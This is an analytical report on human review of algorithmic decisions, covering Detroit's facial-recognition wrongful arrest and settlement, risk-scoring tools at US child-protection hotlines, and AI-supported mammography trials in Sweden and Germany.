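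The contractor took seven minutes. In the research Kovera cites, the cut-off time that best separated accurate from inaccurate identifications was never more than 36 seconds. This is weaker evidence than the other points, because most of that research concerns people recalling a face, and the contractor was comparing two pictures.

Even with a more careful procedure, the lineup would have been biased against Williams. The software had chosen him because he resembled the man in the video, whereas a detective had taken the other five faces from a stock of saved photographs. Anyone looking for the closest resemblance would tend to pick Williams, guilty or not. One of his lawyers told Michigan Public (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024) that the police had in essence used a computer to create "a rigged lineup".

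A witness's identification is much weaker evidence if she would also be likely to pick an innocent lookalike. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5% chance that the suspect is guilty, and that a witness picks a guilty suspect 70% of the time. If she would pick an innocent suspect only 5% of the time, her choice raises the probability of guilt to 42%. If the innocent suspect is a lookalike whom she would pick 60% of the time, her choice raises it only to about 6%, even though the police would hear the same confident identification in both cases.

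Telling a witness that there is a match makes the identification even less reliable. In a 1981 experiment that Kovera describes, Malpass and Devine staged an act of vandalism in a lecture and later showed witnesses a lineup without the vandal. When the instructions suggested that he was there, 78% of the witnesses picked someone, compared with 33% when they were told he might not be. Other research found that a later warning only partly undoes the effect of such a suggestion. These experiments did not use facial recognition, and a claim that a computer has found the man could influence witnesses more or less than these instructions did.

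A real eyewitness would have been better than the contractor, because she would have had her own memory of the thief. But an innocent lookalike might fit that memory too. To support a match, the police need evidence that does not depend on the suspect's appearance, such as fingerprints, phone records or possession of the watches.

### How well people choose from a candidate list

Departments that use facial recognition often rely on the examiner to rule out lookalikes. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested how well people do this. The software searched more than a million Australian passport photographs and produced lists of eight candidates. Half the lists included an older photograph of the person sought. In the main comparison, participants had 18 seconds to pick a face or say that the person wasn't there.

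| Group | People tested | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who check such lists as part of their work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50%. The first two groups scored lower because they picked a stranger from lists without the right person more often than they picked the right person from lists that included him.

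The passport staff checked about 60 lists a day on average, but their accuracy was unrelated to length of service. Individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%. An earlier paper, *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), also found that passport officers were no better than students at matching faces. When the officers compared live people with photo identity cards, they accepted 14% of the "fraudulent" photographs.

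The specialists did better because they made fewer wrong picks. They missed the right person about as often as the other groups did. This skill is useful in police work because a wrong pick can lead officers to an innocent person, while a miss leaves the case where it was. But with only seven specialists, the size of their advantage is uncertain, and the study doesn't show whether it came from training or natural ability. White and colleagues suggest choosing staff by testing them on face matching. A 2018 study, *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, examined which passport staff should review the lists and how to select them.

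Police examiners can take longer than 18 seconds, and the software has improved greatly since 2015. But their task is harder in other ways. They often start from a security camera still, they may face hundreds of candidates, and the right person may seldom be among them. Better software also finds closer lookalikes when the culprit isn't in the database. White and colleagues already suspected this effect because their participants wrongly picked strangers from the software's lists more often than people had in older tests where researchers chose the faces.

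### The 2024 settlement

Williams sued in 2021. The city council approved a $300,000 payment, according to MIRS News' *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit*, and in June 2024 the city also accepted new rules, without admitting liability. The full text is attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024).

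| What the police must now do | What this is meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| Search only in cases of homicide, sexual assault, robbery, aggravated assault or serious home invasion | Putting people at risk of a false match over a lesser crime |
| Refuse unsuitable images | Searches that can return little except lookalikes |
| Have a second examiner and a supervisor sign off on each lead | One examiner's mistake becoming a lead |
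| Attach the lead report to any warrant request, with the image's flaws and the dates of the person's other photographs in the database | A magistrate hearing only of a "hit" |
| Find reliable independent evidence before holding a photo lineup, and keep images from the search out of it | Counting one resemblance as two pieces of evidence |
| Show lineups only to people who saw the culprit in person, one photograph at a time, through an officer who doesn't know who the suspect is | Guesses from a video, and hints from the detective |
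| Find evidence beyond the lead and a lineup choice before any arrest, and obtain written approval from two commanders | Arrests like that of Williams |

The first rule alone would have prevented the search that led to Williams, because shoplifting is not on the list. The police also had to audit arrests and warrants that followed facial recognition leads between February 2017 and August 2023, and to tell prosecutors about any that lacked independent evidence. Detectives who use the technology must learn how it works, including that it is less accurate for people with darker skin. The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028, and the department may not propose weakening its protections before then.

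The requirement for independent evidence is the strongest of these rules because it still works when the same resemblance has produced a false match and misled both the examiner and the witness. Other rules have gaps. The rule on unsuitable images sets no minimum quality, although King had recommended an automatic filter based on measures such as resolution. The second examiner must corroborate the lead but isn't required to study the candidates before learning whom the first examiner chose. (EU law will require two separate confirmations of a biometric match, with exceptions for police.) The lineup rule bans an image that came from the search but, read literally, would allow another photograph of the same lookalike, so the protection depends on the supervisor insisting on independent evidence first.

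The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) calls the settlement's policies the best in the nation for police departments that insist on using facial recognition, though the ACLU considers any police use of it deeply problematic.

### Arrests in other cities

Few departments work under such rules. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (January 2025) described police who ignored their own standards after a match. According to a summary by Best of AI, the newspaper found that 15 of the 23 departments it reviewed had arrested people based on a match alone. Fortune (2025) reported that some officers had called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

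Police relied on problematic witness statements in six of the eight wrongful arrests the Post counted, according to Slashdot's *Arrested by AI* (2025), so what happened in the Williams lineup was not unusual. Christopher Gatlin spent more than 16 months in a Missouri jail, according to the AI Incident Database. Evidence from Alonzo Sawyer's wife reportedly cleared him of an assault in Maryland.

Seven of the eight people were Black. The software probably contributes to this disparity. King cites a 2019 study by the US standards institute NIST in which false-positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of ten to more than a hundred. Police practice may also contribute. Fortune reports that police cameras are disproportionately common in Black and brown neighbourhoods. Kovera thinks racial differences in how much evidence police have before they hold a lineup probably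 explain more wrongful convictions than witnesses' difficulty recognising faces of another race.

Nobody can calculate an error rate from these cases. The Post had earlier obtained records of more than 1,000 criminal investigations and found that the authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about the software, according to Biometric Update's summary. A defendant who doesn't know about the search can't challenge it, and an innocent person who pleads guilty would not be counted. Newser's *A Growing Problem* (2025) reports that the Post thought its eight cases were "probably a small sample of the problem". The ACLU of Georgia has since put the number of known wrongful arrests at more than a dozen.

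### The police case for the tool

The main argument for facial recognition is that it can produce a name when detectives have none. Even King, who wrote for the plaintiff, calls it a very powerful tool, because no human could search 49 million photographs. With good images, it often lists the right person among its candidates. In an independent test on 1.6 million mugshots, White and colleagues' software returned a matching photograph among its top eight candidates in about 90% of searches.

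The police also argue that the fault in cases like this one lies with the investigation. James Craig, Detroit's police chief at the time, blamed "shoddy investigative work" for Williams's arrest, according to the Associated Press' *Detroit says 'shoddy' work led to arrest tied to technology*. But the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) quotes him as saying that the software, used by itself, would misidentify people "96 percent of the time".

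If Craig's estimate is right, one name in 25 is correct, and the matches could still be useful. If each name takes two hours to check, detectives would spend about 50 hours for each correct one, which is little time in a murder investigation. But they must clear the other 24 people quietly, using evidence other than their faces, before arresting anyone. Craig is right that Detroit's detectives failed to do this. The department shares the blame because, according to the ACLU, it had no policy on facial recognition at the time and did not train its officers in the dangers of misusing it.

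None of these arguments includes a count of crimes solved. Detroit's police must now report weekly how many searches they ran and how many produced leads, and annually how many investigations the technology assisted. A count of leads would have included the mistaken match to Williams. To judge the tool, the city would also need to know how many leads detectives later confirmed with other evidence, how many they ruled out, and how many innocent people they questioned or arrested in the process.

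## Child-protection hotlines: risk scores for call screeners

The examiner who picked out Robert Williams had little to go on except the picture the software had already searched. Call screeners at child-protection hotlines have evidence the software lacks, because they hear what the caller says. Several US counties give screeners a computer-generated risk score, and a randomised trial in one of those counties measured what happened to the children afterwards.

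### What a screener decides

Suppose a teacher calls to say that a seven-year-old boy keeps coming to school hungry and won't talk about home. The screener records the allegation and looks up the family. She can "screen in" the report, which sends an investigator to the home, or "screen out" the report, which usually ends the matter. In some cases, she has no choice under the law. Pennsylvania, for example, requires an investigation when the call concerns sexual abuse or bodily injury.

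An unnecessary investigation can traumatize a family, and a wrongly dismissed report can leave a child in danger. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, note that US agencies handle about four million such calls a year and often have only minutes to decide. In the California records they analysed, most children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had an earlier report that nobody investigated. Families often never learn about a report the agency screened out, so a wrong dismissal tends to be discovered only if someone calls again or the child is hurt.

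### The Allegheny tool and its defaults

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. The county's call screeners make more than 80 decisions a day. Before the tool, they had access to records from across county services but couldn't read and make sense of them all for each call. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), they were investigating almost half of the lowest-risk reports and dismissing one in four of the highest-risk ones.

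The tool condenses those records into a number from 1 to 20. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, list its inputs as demographics, earlier contact with child welfare, use of public welfare, criminal and juvenile justice records, and behavioural health records, for everyone connected with the report. The first version predicted both another report about the child and the child's removal from home. The county later dropped the prediction of another report because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse. The score now estimates the likelihood that a judge will order the child's removal within two years. This is an imperfect measure of danger, because a child whose abuse nobody discovers will not be removed.

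The county has changed its rules for using the score several times. In April 2024 they were:

| Score and children's ages | What the screener sees | Default decision |
|---|---|---|
| 18–20, with at least one child under 16 | "High-risk protocol" instead of a number | Investigate |
| 1–12, with all children aged 7 or older | "Low-risk protocol" | Don't investigate |
| Anything else | The number | None |

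A supervisor can override either default. The investigator never sees the score, so it can't influence what she concludes at the family's home.

A default makes agreeing with the tool easier than disagreeing. In interviews for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022), some screeners described feeling pressure to follow the score or being reluctant to do the extra work of opposing it. Overrides were still common. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that staff followed the default in only 61% of the referrals flagged for investigation between December 2016 and November 2018. This shows that staff felt able to disagree, but the figure doesn't measure whether they were right to do so.

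The low-risk default is more dangerous than the high-risk one, as with security alerts that software closes automatically, because nobody visits a family that the tool wrongly clears. But a person has at least listened to the call, whereas nobody looks at the social media posts that fall below the FBI's threshold.

### When the tool displayed wrong scores

For part of the tool's first period of use, a technical fault gave screeners some wrong scores. Live database queries sometimes returned zero when they shouldn't have, so a family's earlier contact with the agency could be left out of the calculation. A few inputs also changed for ordinary reasons, such as staff later identifying a different person as the suspected abuser. Most displayed scores were still correct or close.

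De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones screeners had seen. They used 11,802 referrals from August 2016 to December 2017, leaving out those on which screeners had no choice. The overall share of referrals investigated stayed at about 45% after the tool arrived, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among children whose correct score called for the high-risk default.

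Screeners therefore paid attention to the tool, but they did not follow it when it was wrong as much as when it was right:

- When the displayed score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, they investigated almost 60% of cases. They investigated around 30% of the other cases with the same displayed scores.
- When the tool flagged a case for investigation, they investigated 66% of the time. The figure fell to 57% for cases that it should not have flagged.

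Resistance was clearly weaker when the score was too high. Except in the highest band, screeners treated overestimated cases much like correctly scored ones.

The investigators' findings suggest that the screeners had good reasons for referring families for investigation despite low scores. Among the investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. The investigators did not see the scores, although they may have read some of the same records as the screeners.

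Hearing the allegation helped the screeners, as did access to the county database, which still showed the records the software had counted as zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The tool gave no reasons for its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a list of inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have persuaded screeners that they didn't need to look at the records themselves.

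Screeners could have produced the same pattern without noticing that any score was wrong, simply by glancing at the number and then judging the family from the records. The study is therefore good evidence for giving reviewers their own access to the facts, but weaker evidence that people can sense when a machine's output is wrong.

This protection may also weaken as experienced screeners retire. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* found that less experienced screeners' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior colleagues who had worked without the tool, so newer staff may also follow wrong scores more closely.

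### Racial disparity with and without the screeners

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, asked what would have happened if the Allegheny tool had made the decisions alone. The county then sent them a corrected dataset, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, repeated the calculations. The corrected figures cover reports on which screeners had a choice:

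| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The last row counts every child the tool labelled high-risk as investigated. That would be about 59% of Black and white children combined, whereas the screeners investigated about 47%, so part of the difference between the tool's racial gap and the screeners' comes from the higher investigation rate. If only the children the tool flagged for the default were investigated, the rates would be 32.5% for Black children and 20.8% for white children, a gap of 11.7 points. The screeners' gap is smaller than the tool's at either cut-off, so the main finding holds, but the size of the difference depends on the cut-off.

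The gap in actual investigations hardly changed after the tool arrived, though the title of Cheng and colleagues' paper could give the impression that it fell sharply. The screeners reduced the disparity only relative to what it would have been if the tool had made the decisions alone.

The workers seem to have reduced racial disparities partly by discounting old records. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a GroupLens blog post on the study, describes a worker who read criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs, and who considered a prison term from ten years earlier irrelevant.

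A gap in investigation rates does not by itself show who was treated unfairly, since the groups may differ in how many of their children are in danger. Comparing accuracy might help, but the result reversed when the dataset was corrected. In the original data, the tool alone would have been right about 51.0% of children and the screeners about 46.5%. In the corrected data, the tool would have been right about 48.4% and the screeners about 50.4%. Both comparisons check decisions against later events such as removals, which depend on whether anyone investigated. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their data can show which was more accurate.

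### The Colorado trial

Grimon and Mills tested a similar tool in a Colorado county, which the Allegheny department identifies as Larimer, from November 2020 to March 2022. The trial included 4,681 children in 2,832 referrals. The first time a household was reported during the trial, software randomly assigned it to have its scores shown or hidden. The household kept that assignment if it was reported again, so scores for the control group stayed hidden throughout.

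Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to review new reports. Someone read the caller's account aloud, and then a team member, usually the supervisor, opened the tool. For households in the treatment group, it showed each child's score from 1 to 20, with the highest one most prominent, and the chance of removal within two years at each score, such as 14% for 15 and 48% for 20. For households in the control group, it showed no score. The team then talked until everyone agreed. Teams investigated about 30% of the reports, and they mentioned the score in their notes for at least 73% of the discussions where it was available.

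The model had less information than the team. It relied mostly on the family's past involvement with child protection and used neither race nor the new allegation. Given one child who was later removed from home and one who was not, it would score the removed child higher about 76% of the time.

The researchers measured harm through statewide hospital records, counting visits from 30 days after assignment:

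| Outcome | Control group | Change with the tool | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury visits per child | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Substance-related visits per child | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| High-priority visits per child | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Combined harm index | 0 (by definition) | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Children in the worst 1% on the index | 1.5% | −60% | 0.004 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect. The 21% drop in injuries falls just short of the usual 0.05 standard, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% fewer injuries to 2% more. The combined index meets the standard, but Grimon and Mills specified its six components in advance, not the index itself or the comparison of the worst 1%. All six components moved in the right direction, and the tool did not lead to more investigations overall.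 The trial makes a benefit likely, but another trial would have to confirm its size.

The results on disparities are less certain. The estimates suggest that the tool cut differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income by 50 to 80%, but none of these reductions is statistically significant. The clearest change was for Black children with below-average risk scores. Without the tool, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate them than other children with similar scores, while the rates were comparable when teams had the tool. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23.

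### How the teams used the score

Grimon and Mills report that children with high scores were hardly more likely to be investigated than children with low ones, whether or not the team saw the score. If the investigation rate were the same at every score, teams would have declined to investigate about 70% of the highest-scoring children. The main results do not include an override rate, and the tool made no recommendation that a team could override.

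The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because state law can require an investigation of a low-scoring child or rule one out for a high-scoring child. Grimon and Mills instead simulated such a group from the control data. They ranked the children by score and assumed that the algorithm would select the top 30% for investigation. When the algorithm and the team agreed, they could use the child's actual outcome. When only the team had chosen to investigate, Grimon and Mills assumed that the child would have done just as well without the visit, which favours the algorithm. When only the algorithm would have selected the child, they tried a range of values for how much a visit might help.

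Teams with the tool did slightly better than the simulated algorithm for realistic values, but the difference was not statistically significant. Grimon and Mills write in their abstract that people and the algorithm together would outperform automation, which is a stronger claim than this result supports. Still, the assumptions favoured the algorithm, so the fact that the teams matched it is some evidence against automating the decision. Using the algorithm alone would also have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children than teams without the tool investigated.

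Another comparison bears on Allegheny's high-risk default. Control teams, who could not see the score, dismissed some children with the maximum score of 20, and those children later suffered almost 0.6 standard deviations more harm than average. An automatic investigation might have helped many of them. When teams could see the score, the children with a 20 whom they dismissed suffered only about 0.1 standard deviations more harm than average. Seeing the score appears to have achieved most of what a default would have, at least for a team of five who discuss every case. A single screener and her supervisor might need the default more.

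### Better outcomes without close agreement

The score could protect children even though the teams didn't investigate according to it. Part of the explanation is that the score predicts how likely a bad outcome is, while the team has to decide how much an investigation would help. Suppose one child has a 40% chance of serious harm, but a caseworker already visits every week, so another investigation would lower it only to 38%. A second child has a 15% chance, which an investigation would lower to 5%. The score ranks the first child higher, but investigating the second would prevent five times as much harm. In the trial, 30% of the children with the highest score had been investigated in the previous year.

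The teams did get better at choosing which children to investigate. When the teams had the tool, investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they were sent to see, up from 6%. The children whose cases the teams dismissed also suffered less harm afterwards, though the evidence for that is weaker (p about 0.07).

Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams the effort of piecing together a family's past and let them concentrate on what had changed. When teams had the tool, their notes mentioned siblings or custody 4.1 percentage points more often, and used words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate" 4.3 points more often. Nearly all the benefit came from complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. Their explanation is plausible but hard to prove, because they chose the word lists to match their own ideas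 about how the tool might work, and they can't rule out that seeing any number reminded teams to look at the family's history.

The value of the team's review depended on information the model lacked. The team had heard the allegation, which gave it separate grounds for disagreeing with the score, much as the university's security analysts knew that tunnels were ordinary on campus. An FBI reviewer who reads the same synopsis as the model doesn't have that advantage. The county kept the model's inputs narrow, partly to remind workers that their own knowledge mattered. A model that also read the allegation might predict better, but it would leave the team less to add. The trial didn't test which arrangement protects more children.

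A flat relationship between scores and decisions could also mean that workers are ignoring the tool. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers disregarded middling scores and noticed very high or low ones, but seldom changed a decision to match. When they disagreed with the algorithm, they said it relied too much on history and didn't account for context. Wildeman concludes that the tools' impact may be modest. The hospital records in the Colorado trial are so useful because transcripts alone can't show whether a team used the score wisely or barely used it.

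### Whose records the score uses

Critics' main objection is that the data describe some families much more fully than others. If one mother is treated for depression at a county clinic and another by a private therapist, only the first is likely to have a record that the tool can use. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare (2023)* reports an argument that the authorities already watch some families too closely, and that tools such as Allegheny's build this into their scores. An investigation adds to a family's record, which can raise the family's score the next time someone calls.

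The American Civil Liberties Union's analysis, summarised in *Pennsylvania County's Family Screening Tool Allegedly Exhibited Discriminatory Effects*, found that the Allegheny tool led to higher screen-in rates for Black families and gave higher scores to households with disabled residents. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners were no more willing to override the default for families in wealthier neighbourhoods. This is reassuring about the screeners, but it doesn't show whether the scores were fair to poorer families.

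Contesting a score is also hard. In Allegheny, the investigator who visits a family has never seen the score and can't explain it. A family there whose score was wrong because of the database fault would have had no obvious way to find out. In the Colorado county, the developers and the agency agreed not to disclose which of the possible inputs the model used. EU passengers, by contrast, must be able to understand how the screening criteria work.

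New York City uses different algorithms, which have drawn similar complaints. Defector's *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing* reports that earlier contact with the agency counts in a family's score even if the agency found no abuse. The agency says the algorithms need no public oversight because they only prioritise cases for staff to review. This is a weak reply, since the order of review can determine which families get the closest attention.

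### How the counties reply, and where the tools are in use

Allegheny's department replies that the score only supports the first decision, that staff can overrule it, and that the alternatives are worse. In California, researchers compared a similar model with a checklist that caseworkers fill in by hand. Of the 7% of children each method rated riskiest, 74.9% of the model's group and 50.3% of the checklist's later entered foster care. Such models are trained to predict foster care, which gives the model an advantage, but its group also had a higher rate of confirmed abuse (33.0% against 12.8%).

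The department says the tool has narrowed racial disparities. An evaluation it commissioned, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2023), found smaller racial differences in outcomes after the tool and related policy changes. Rittenhouse (2026) reports smaller gaps in both screening and removals. An earlier version of that research put the gap in investigations among the highest-risk referrals at 10.6 percentage points before the tool and 1.8 after it. This result can be consistent with Stapleton and colleagues' finding of little overall change, because the research compares children with similar scores, covers a later period and uses referrals that the tool did not affect as a comparison.

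The department has called this research independent, but Rittenhouse wrote the earlier version with Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, two of the people who built the tool. The Colorado trial is also part of a research programme that those two lead. These ties are a reason to want outside researchers to replicate the findings, though the trial's hospital data came from outside the child-protection agency. Even if the tool narrows gaps between groups, that doesn't help an individual family correct a wrong record.

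The department's web page, *Allegheny County Department of Human Services' Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, still describes the tool as in use. In 2024 the department listed Los Angeles County and three Colorado counties, including Larimer, among other users of such tools. Oregon dropped its tool in 2022 after concerns about bias. According to StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?*, only a handful of agencies have adopted the technology, but federal officials are encouraging more to do so, and Idaho has planned a statewide launch. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), an advocacy newsletter opposed to such tools, reports that the federal government has offered $6 million for pilots, some at hotline intake.

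## Breast-cancer screening: AI decides how many radiologists read a scan

Breast-cancer screening works much like the security and police workflows, but it has better evidence about what happens to the cases that people and software dismiss. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the evidence that AI helps with image reading is strongest for breast screening and colonoscopy, because researchers have run randomised trials in both. The largest breast-screening trial so far included over 20 times as many people as the trial in Colorado's child-protection service, and the researchers waited two years to see which cancers screening had missed.

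### Why two radiologists read each scan

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays). They can refer a doubtful case to a consensus meeting, where radiologists decide whether to recall the woman for further tests, which may include a biopsy. Recalling her and clearing her are both consequential decisions.

A second radiologist can find cancers that the first one missed, whereas the officer who reviews airline passenger matches can only remove names from a list. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. That is about one more cancer for every 2,300 extra readings, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

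### How the Swedish trial divided the work

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) ran at four screening sites in southwest Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022. It used a commercial program called Transpara:

1. After a woman's mammogram, a computer randomly assigned her scan to AI-supported reading or to standard double reading.
2. In the AI group, Transpara gave the scan a cancer risk score from 1 to 10.
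3. A scan with a score of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and a scan with a score of 10 went to two.
4. The radiologist, who could see the score, first read the images without any marks.
5. If the score was 8 or higher, the radiologist then turned on marks that highlighted suspicious areas.
6. The radiologist cleared the woman, recalled her or referred the case to a consensus meeting.

At least one radiologist reads every scan in this workflow. The software failed to analyse a scan 342 times, and each time the scan went to standard double reading. Because these failures were visible, they led to more human attention, whereas the database fault in Allegheny County produced wrong scores that looked normal.

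Lång and colleagues published the cancers found at each score among the first 40,000 women in the AI group:

| AI score | Women | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,100 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

A second reader is clearly more useful on a scan scored 10 than on one scored 3. But the table includes only cancers that someone found, so it can't show how many a radiologist overlooked in the low-scoring scans.

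The software also labelled the riskiest 1% or so of scans as extra high risk. The trial instructed radiologists to recall women with this label unless the finding was an obvious false positive. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 655 women had the label and that radiologists recalled only 38.9% of them. Recalling the other 400 or so would have raised the number of recalls in the AI group by more than a third. The radiologists evidently felt free to disagree with the software, and they could judge from the same images.

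### What the trial found

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results in January. The table combines them with the earlier figures from Hernström and colleagues:

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
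| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false positives. Nobody timed the readings, but if a radiologist reads 50 scans an hour, as Lång and colleagues assume, the AI group saved about 970 hours.

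The trial removed the second reader from most scans and also gave the remaining readers scores and marks. The results therefore support making both changes together. They don't show that a programme could safely drop the second reader without giving the first one this help.

### The cancers that screening missed

When a radiologist clears a woman, nobody takes a biopsy to check, so on the day of the screening a missed cancer can't be told apart from a healthy breast. Counting the cancers found doesn't show how many were missed, because a new workflow might find 76 more cancers of one kind while overlooking 30 of another.

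The researchers therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years if no further screening is due. This is the closest any of these cases comes to a direct count of false negatives. It is possible because a growing tumour eventually causes symptoms and Sweden records cancer diagnoses in a registry.

Even so, an interval cancer isn't always a reader's mistake. Dense breast tissue can hide a tumour, and some tumours grow quickly between screenings, as Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* explains. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw no sign of cancer in 69% of the scans. The trial therefore needed a control group. Random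 assignment should give both groups about the same number of undetectable cancers, so a large difference in interval cancers between the groups would probably come from how the scans were read.

The researchers decided before the trial that AI-supported reading would be acceptable if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers. The AI group had 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the workflow narrowly passed. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports the 12% as a reduction caused by AI, but a difference of 11 cancers could easily be chance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, correctly describes the difference as non-significant.

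The 20% limit could also allow a much larger percentage rise in overlooked cancers. If 31% of interval cancers were visible on the earlier scan, as in the Swiss study, an 18% rise in interval cancers could mean nearly 60% more visible cancers overlooked. The trial's results make a rise of that size unlikely but can't exclude a smaller one.

The interval cancers also help in judging one of the MASAI trial's more unusual choices, which was to show radiologists the AI score from the start. Talbert, by contrast, wants to hide confidence scores until an analyst has recorded a first judgement. Lång and colleagues write that they wanted to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". A radiologist should recall fewer healthy women when the score shows that cancer is very unlikely, and look harder when it shows that cancer is fairly likely.

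The danger is that radiologists glance at low-scoring scans and miss cancers. Lång and colleagues concluded from the unchanged false-positive rate that the scores had not caused harmful automation bias, but that rate shows only that high scores didn't lead radiologists to recall too many healthy women. Undue trust in low scores would show up as more interval cancers, so the 2026 result is more relevant, and it is mostly reassuring.

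### An alert after the radiologist has decided

The German study PRAIM tested a different arrangement at 12 screening sites (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Two radiologists still read every scan, and either could send it to a consensus meeting. A program called Vara labelled 57% of scans "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist using the program judged one of these scans unsuspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again.

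In the group read with AI support, the safety net worked out as follows:

- Scans the software considered highly suspicious: 3,959
- Scans on which a radiologist saw the alert: 2,233
- Alerts the radiologist accepted: 1,077
- Women recalled after an accepted alert: 541
- Cancers found among those women: 204

About 38% of the recalls that followed an accepted alert found cancer, compared with 14.5% of all recalls in the AI group.

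The radiologist examines the images before seeing which areas the AI would mark, so the AI's answer doesn't influence the first judgement. A radiologist who already suspects cancer sees no alert, so an alert can only add possible cancers and never dismiss one. Some of these additions lead to unnecessary recalls, which the consensus meeting limits. The programme also gets a record of how often radiologists change their minds.

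Eisemann and colleagues say that screening would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers. This may be somewhat too strong, because in most of the AI group only one of the two radiologists used the program, and the other might have noticed some of the cancers without it.

The "normal" label doesn't protect independence in the same way, because the radiologist sees it before opening the scan. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans with this label and 30 seconds on scans with neither a label nor an alert. That may be a sensible use of time, but the published counts contain a small warning sign. Radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 "normal" scans in the AI group and 0.23 per 1,000 in the control group. The difference may be due to chance, since the rates are based on only 45 cancers, or to radiologists choosing which scans to read with the program.

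A programme could avoid this problem by never showing the radiologists the AI's result. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which the AI worked as an independent third reader. Scans that it scored above a set level went to the consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had selected them.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody had read the "normal" scans, reading would have fallen by 57% and recalls by 15%, while the detection rate would still have been 16.7% above the control group's. The programme would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found among these scans in the AI group. Finding them took 1,905 recalls in total. It also took about 170 hours of reading per cancer, if both readers averaged the 39 seconds per scan measured with the AI software. Some health services may decide that this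 is too much. But if nobody reads these scans, only follow-up can show whether the software has started to miss more cancers.

### What PRAIM can't show without random assignment

PRAIM was much larger and more varied than MASAI, covering 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. But the radiologists decided scan by scan whether to use the AI program, and the AI group received easier scans as a result. Some radiologists read the "normal" scans with the AI program and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI program at first lacked a zoom function they needed for difficult cases.

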